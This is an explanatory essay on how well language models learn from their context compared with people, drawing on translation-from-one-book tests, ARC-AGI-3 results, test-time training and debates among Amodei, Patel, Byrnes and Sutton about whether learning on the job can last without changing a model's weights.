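These results show that more examples help, but not how many a perfect learner would have needed. Joo and Klabjan (2025) measured this on an artificial problem in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*. Each prompt gave noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves, and the model had to predict the next point without knowing how many waves there were. Joo and Klabjan trained small transformers on such prompts and compared them with Bayesian model averaging, which no method can beat on average on this problem. Bayesian model averaging considers every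 possible number of waves and weights each by its probability.

Their measure is the performance ratio:

ratio = examples the transformer needs to reach a given error / examples the best method needs

A ratio of 1 is perfect, meaning the transformer needed no extra examples. For easy targets, which took about 19 examples or fewer on average, the ratio was at most 1.1, or 10% extra. It rose to about 1.2 for harder targets and about 1.45 for the hardest. The transformer also did worse than simpler statistical methods that choose one number of waves and keep it. On the more demanding targets, it failed in about a fifth of cases even with three times as many examples as the best of these methods used.

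Joo and Klabjan trace this to a small error that more examples don't remove. For illustration, they suppose that the ideal learner's error after t examples is C/√t and the transformer's is C/√t + ε. To reach an error of q, the ideal learner then needs C²/q² examples and the transformer needs C²/(q − ε)². With the invented values C = 1 and ε = 0.05, the ideal learner needs 25 examples to reach an error of 0.2, and the transformer needs about 44. For an error of 0.1, they need 100 and 400, and no number of examples would bring the transformer's error down to 0.05.

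Joo and Klabjan conclude that the inefficiency is inherent to in-context learning. Their proof assumes that the extra error never vanishes, a pattern they observed in small models on one family of problems. Larger models had less extra error but showed the same pattern. They also compare in-context learning with a mathematical ideal that people fall short of too.

### A language from one book

One of the best-known comparisons with a person uses Kalamang, the rare language that Patel brought up with Chollet, which has almost no presence online. Tanzer and colleagues built the test, Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model has to translate new sentences using a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and some translated sentences. Translations are scored with chrF, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference.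 A linguist who used the same materials scored 57.0 when translating into Kalamang, and the best early model scored 45.8.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context could hold the whole book, scored 59.1. Pichai and Hassabis announced the model in February 2024 in *Our next-generation model*, where they wrote that it learns to translate into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content".

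Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which part of the book the model had learned from. They separated the book's translated examples from its grammatical explanations and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model. They scored the results with a variant of chrF that also accounts for word order, so their scores can't be compared with those above.

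| Material in the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the book's explanations helped with translation. For translation into English, the book's examples alone worked as well as the whole book, at less than a fifth of the length. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but the gap fell to 0.7 when the team laid the examples out neatly with word-by-word glosses. Scores closely followed how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in the prompt. The team also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's examples, and it scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

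So the model learned to translate from about 1,200 example sentences rather than by studying the language's grammar. Aycock and colleagues also criticise the human baseline, because the test had only 50 short sentences in each direction and the person may have kept learning from them during the test. In Google's follow-up, the same non-fluent person rated both the model's translations and their own.

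Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, give some reason to doubt that a person would make better use of a grammar's explanations than a language model does. They digitised a printed grammar of Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers in and around Nigeria. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 sentences using the grammar and a dictionary, and scored 19.3 on chrF. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the same materials and 19.2 with only the dictionary and the grammar's example sentences. Native speakers seldom found any of these translations as natural as a native speaker's. The full grammar gave the linguist no clear advantage, but he was the only linguist tested, and nobody tested him with the example sentences alone.

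In both languages, the model roughly matched a trained linguist working from the same materials. Kanuri was much harder for both, partly because the test sentences were longer and more natural than those in a typical grammar book.

### The same facts for people and models

Han and McClelland (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*. They invented a ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill and taught it through eight true-or-false questions about neighbours in the ranking, such as whether Lincoln is better than Einstein. The two neighbours' names always appeared in the same order. Seventy-two people went through the questions 20 times with feedback. Three open models with 67 to 70 billion weights learned the same answers, either by fine-tuning or from a prompt that listed earlier questions with their answers.

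The prompted models passed 90% accuracy within two repetitions. People took ten on average, and the fine-tuned models took 35. On this measure, in-context learning was faster than human learning. But the prompted models could use every earlier answer in the prompt, while people had to remember theirs. The fine-tuned models also had to store what they learned, and they were slower than people, at least with the training settings that Han and McClelland chose.

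The second stage tested whether the learners could use what they had learned, by reversing the names and asking about pairs that were not neighbours in the ranking. Someone who knows that Lincoln is better than Einstein, and Einstein better than Presley, should be able to work out that Presley is worse than Lincoln. People scored 90% when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, the expected order, and 86% when it put Presley first. The fine-tuned models scored 79% and 73%. They still answered the original questions perfectly but were at chance when the names were reversed. The prompted models did better than the fine-tuned ones but worse than people, even when they could reason in writing before answering, and an unexpected ranking lowered their scores more.

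The human scores are somewhat inflated because Han and McClelland left out the 18 people who had not learned the original answers well enough. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a current model that reasons at length would probably handle a ranking of five names easily.

More than half of the remaining 54 people said they had kept the whole ranking in mind while learning, although nobody had told them to build one. By the test, 37 were doing so, and they were about ten points more accurate than the rest and quicker. One of the models, Llama 3.1, scored almost perfectly when Han and McClelland gave it the finished ranking in place of the separate answers, so it could use a good summary of the facts even though it had not produced one itself.

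## Whether what is learned lasts and builds up

The prompted models in Han and McClelland's experiment learned the chess ranking faster than people did. But the models would lose what they had learned once the prompt was removed, while people could still remember it after the experiment.

### Working memory and long-term memory

Psychologists often distinguish between people's quick grasp of a rule, which relies on working memory, and their slow improvement through practice. A beginner can work out how a chess knight moves in a minute but may need years to learn to judge a complex position. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) propose that in-context learning resembles the quick kind of learning and in-weights learning the slow kind. They tested the parallel by giving small transformers tasks from experiments on people.

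In one task, people learn where 25 coloured animals belong on a five-by-five grid. The colour determines the column and the animal determines the row, or the other way round. Participants study nine of the animals and then place the other 16. In the original experiment, 47 of 58 people managed this when related examples came in blocks (for example, one animal in every colour, then every animal in one colour), compared with 36 of 60 when the same kind of examples came in random order. On tasks without a simple rule, people tend to learn better from a random order.

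The networks reproduced both effects. A network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with a random order, because in the blocked order the second block overwrote what it had learned from the first (*catastrophic forgetting*). This network also failed to place the animals it had not studied. Russin and colleagues then trained a network on 12,000 similar tasks until it could learn new ones in context. With its weights frozen, it placed the unseen animals almost perfectly, and it did better with the blocked order. When the team rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that no simple rule applied, in-context learning failed. Once they let the weights change again, the network could learn the studied examples, and a random order worked better.

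That network did better with blocks because its training tasks were all blocked. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed the same advantage, though nobody had trained them on such tasks.

Russin and colleagues randomly cut off the network's access to some of the examples in its context, which is roughly equivalent to overloading a person's working memory. The network learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but it remembered more when they later tested it without any examples. Mistakes drive changes to the weights, so a network that solves a task from its context stores little in them. In experiments on people, a heavier load on working memory similarly slows learning but improves later recall.

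The parallel supports the sceptics in one respect. A person who holds a rule in working memory can also store it in long-term memory, though less firmly than if they had struggled to learn it. A language model with frozen weights cannot store the rule, however well it learns it in context.

### Months on the job

Amodei and Patel argued in February 2026 about how much this matters. Patel said his video editors spend months learning his and his audience's tastes. A language model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, he said, but he had no way to help it improve over time as he could with an employee. Amodei replied that in programming, few users complain that a model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel said programming is a special case because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his own view, since a model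 that reads the codebase gets from its context what a new employee might take six months to learn.

Both are partly right. The example shows that a context can replace months of experience when the results of that experience are written down. But much of what an editor learns is never written down, although Amodei suggested that a model could study past edits and ask the staff questions.

Later in the interview, Amodei said that "real learning" happens in context, and compared it to human learning on the job, though its effects are a little weaker and shorter-lived. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought this learning, together with the broad knowledge models get from training, might be enough for most economically valuable work.

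Patel and Amodei also disagreed about longer contexts. Patel said that context lengths had barely grown for about two years and that users found models got worse as the context filled up. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Models get worse when developers train them on short texts and then serve them with long ones, and long contexts use a lot of memory on the chips. He guessed that within one to three years a model would match an editor with six months' experience, but gave this only about even odds.

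A model can also keep notes, and the online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how these could replace changes to the weights. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, which stay in its context, and longer documentation, which it can look up. Suppose it has a context of a million tokens and needs half of that for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, the essay argues, the developer may have released a better model that can compress the old notes and carry on. If the model wrote only 100 tokens of memories for each task, the space would last 500 days.

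Claude and ChatGPT already keep notes of this kind, but according to the essay they don't yet do it very well. To write a useful note, a model has to identify what it has learned that a fresh copy would lack.

### Learning a new game

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, gives some evidence on how much of what a model learns can be kept in notes. Its score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number taken by people new to the game. A score of 100% means the model completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the benchmark's semi-private games was 0.51% in March 2026 and only 7.78% in July, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

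That puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to forgetting. The score tripled when the model could keep its past reasoning and the software used compaction, which condenses older material so the model can keep working within a limited context. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

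Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against the record of past moves, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99% on the public games this way, with no change to their weights.

In the latest results, released on 4 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a set-up called a provider adapter, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winner of the accompanying competition, whose solution is open source and runs offline, scored 72.56%. So the best systems can now learn these games in as few moves as a first-time human player, if the software around the model preserves enough of its work.

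That condition matters for the proposal to rely on notes. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored much lower with notes alone, which suggests that the notes left out something it needed, even within a single short game. There is far more to remember in a job, although later models may write better notes.

### Byrnes's argument and the replies

Byrnes argued in March 2026 that no amount of context or note-taking can replace changes to the weights. He imagined a program that learns the video game Breakout from scratch, by trial and error, over a million steps. A second network trains on recordings of this process until it can imitate them, and then its weights are frozen. Byrnes denies that it could go on learning as the first program does:

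1. Learning of this kind is a long chain of changes to the weights, and each change depends on the ones before it.
2. A frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of all these changes using only its activations.
3. In practice, nobody can find out where millions of such steps lead without carrying them out.
4. Anyone who does carry them out is running the original learning algorithm, with weights that change, and no longer relying on the frozen network.

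He extends this to models that developers train by trial and error to learn in context.

In another thought experiment, Byrnes imagines a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, whose users then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books, though nobody has run the experiment. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and each layer of a transformer can build only on the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many of these steps the model can take each time it produces a token. A student would need weeks to learn the material, but her brain would change as she studied, and sentences that had meant nothing to her would become clear.

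One critic replied that a model can get around the limit by writing, because a conclusion from the last layer becomes text that the first layer can use at the next step. The critic added that the stored activations for earlier text can have much the same effect as updated weights. Byrnes answered that the model's own writing is just more textbook, which it has to interpret again for every token. The critic thought that training could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself and to try another when one failed, but conceded that current models are bad at this and that it might be very inefficient.

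Others cited transformers trained on records of another program's learning. These transformers reportedly improved at new tasks with their weights frozen. Byrnes suspects that they mostly copy good strategies they have already seen. He proposed ending the records before the other program has finished improving, to see whether the transformer gets any further than that program had. One commenter cited a published graph as an example of a transformer doing so, but then agreed that they had misread it.

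The third premise is convincing if a model has to reproduce exactly what another algorithm would have learned, but it only needs some way of becoming good at the task. Models with frozen weights have found one on ARC-AGI-3, though those games are short and nothing in them has the depth of linear algebra. Byrnes's argument therefore seems stronger for a whole new field than for a job whose concepts are mostly familiar. His critic made a similar point about AI research, where a model might make a lot of progress with ideas it already has.

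### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), objects to language models on more basic grounds. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that learning means trying things and seeing what happens, while language models only mimic people. Patel countered that a model working on a mathematics problem can notice that its approach is wrong and switch to another. Sutton was not persuaded. He said that language models "will not be surprised by what happens next", and he thinks they do not change as a result of it.

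He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he rejects the term *continual learning* as redundant because "all learning is continual." He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

Sutton's claim that language models don't change in response to events, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 results. A model playing an unfamiliar game has to act, see what happens and revise its idea of the rules. His objection is much stronger as a claim about lasting change, because the revision is lost when the context ends.

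### Changing the weights for a single puzzle

If frozen weights are the problem, an obvious remedy is to let them change. *Test-time training* does this briefly, just before the model answers. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to the original ARC puzzles, each of which has between two and seven worked examples. For each puzzle, the method works as follows:

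1. The software sets one example aside and treats it as a question, with the remaining examples as the prompt. It repeats this for each example, so a puzzle with three examples yields three practice problems.
2. It makes more practice problems by reordering the examples, flipping or rotating the grids and swapping the colours. The underlying pattern stays the same. The team allowed at most 250 problems per puzzle.
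3. It trains a small set of extra weights on these problems and leaves the model's own weights as they were.
4. The model answers several transformed copies of the real question. The software reverses the transformations and takes a vote, and the two most popular answers become the two attempts that ARC allows.

The scores below are for the 400 public evaluation puzzles.

| Solver | Puzzles solved |
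|---|---|
| 8-billion-weight model, prompted with the examples | 18.3% |
| Same model with test-time training and voting | 47.1% |
| Another team's fine-tuned model, with the same method | 53.0% |
| That model combined with a program-writing system | about 62% |
| Average person | 60.2% |
| Best person | 97.8% |

The 18.3% came from a model the team had already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles, not from an ordinary language model. The combined system scored lower on a hidden set of puzzles, at 47.5%.

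The prompted model had the same examples as the trained one, so plain prompting left much of their information unused. Some of the gain on ARC came from the voting, but the method also helped without it. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult tasks mostly in ordinary language, Akyürek and colleagues used ten examples per task and no voting, and accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. When they trained the model on the examples as separate questions and answers, rather than as practice in using a prompt, it reached only 51.5%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from making the model better at learning each task in context.

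This doesn't mean that hard puzzles require a change of weights. The same paper lists a score of 82.8% for the reasoning model o3.

The extra weights don't last, either, because each puzzle gets its own set, which isn't used for the next one. When the team trained one shared set on all the ARC puzzles, the model solved about a quarter fewer of them than with separate sets. A shared set did help on BIG-Bench Hard, where the tasks are easier to tell apart and some are closely related. A system can therefore change its weights without building up knowledge.

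A later study, *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026), measured how much practice this kind of learning takes in two small networks built for ARC, which are not language models. In every comparison, scores were better with about 100,000 practice presentations per example than with about 5,000. One of the networks, VARC, solved 35.5% of the puzzles with no earlier training and 40% with it.

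The network went over altered forms of each puzzle's examples some 300,000 times, which took 20 to 30 minutes per puzzle on a powerful graphics chip. Its learning looks very fast if one counts only the original examples, typically three per puzzle. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each condition only once, so the small differences between conditions are uncertain, but the effect of more practice was consistent. After each puzzle, the network went back to its earlier state.

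### From the context into the weights

For learning to build up, a model would have to store what it learns and still be able to use it flexibly. Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to achieve this. Han and McClelland's fine-tuned models knew the chess ranking only in the order they had learned it. In 2025 Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on invented facts that could not have been in the pre-training data. Models that had the facts in their context were generally better at reversing a relation or drawing a simple logical conclusion than models fine-tuned on the same facts. But fine-tuned models could handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge.

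As a remedy, Lampinen and colleagues proposed using in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. The model draws inferences from the facts in its context, and the developer then adds these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned this way generalised better. In-context learning might therefore contribute to lasting knowledge, even though its effects do not last by themselves.

Doing this continually, in a model that people are using, is harder. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, this is because new training tends to cause catastrophic forgetting and a day's work supplies very little data to train on. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic was working on the problem and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. By early December, no leading developer appeared to have released a general-purpose model that keeps updating its own weights as it works.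 What a deployed model learns on the job is kept in notes and saved context, and it reaches the weights only if the developer includes it in later training.
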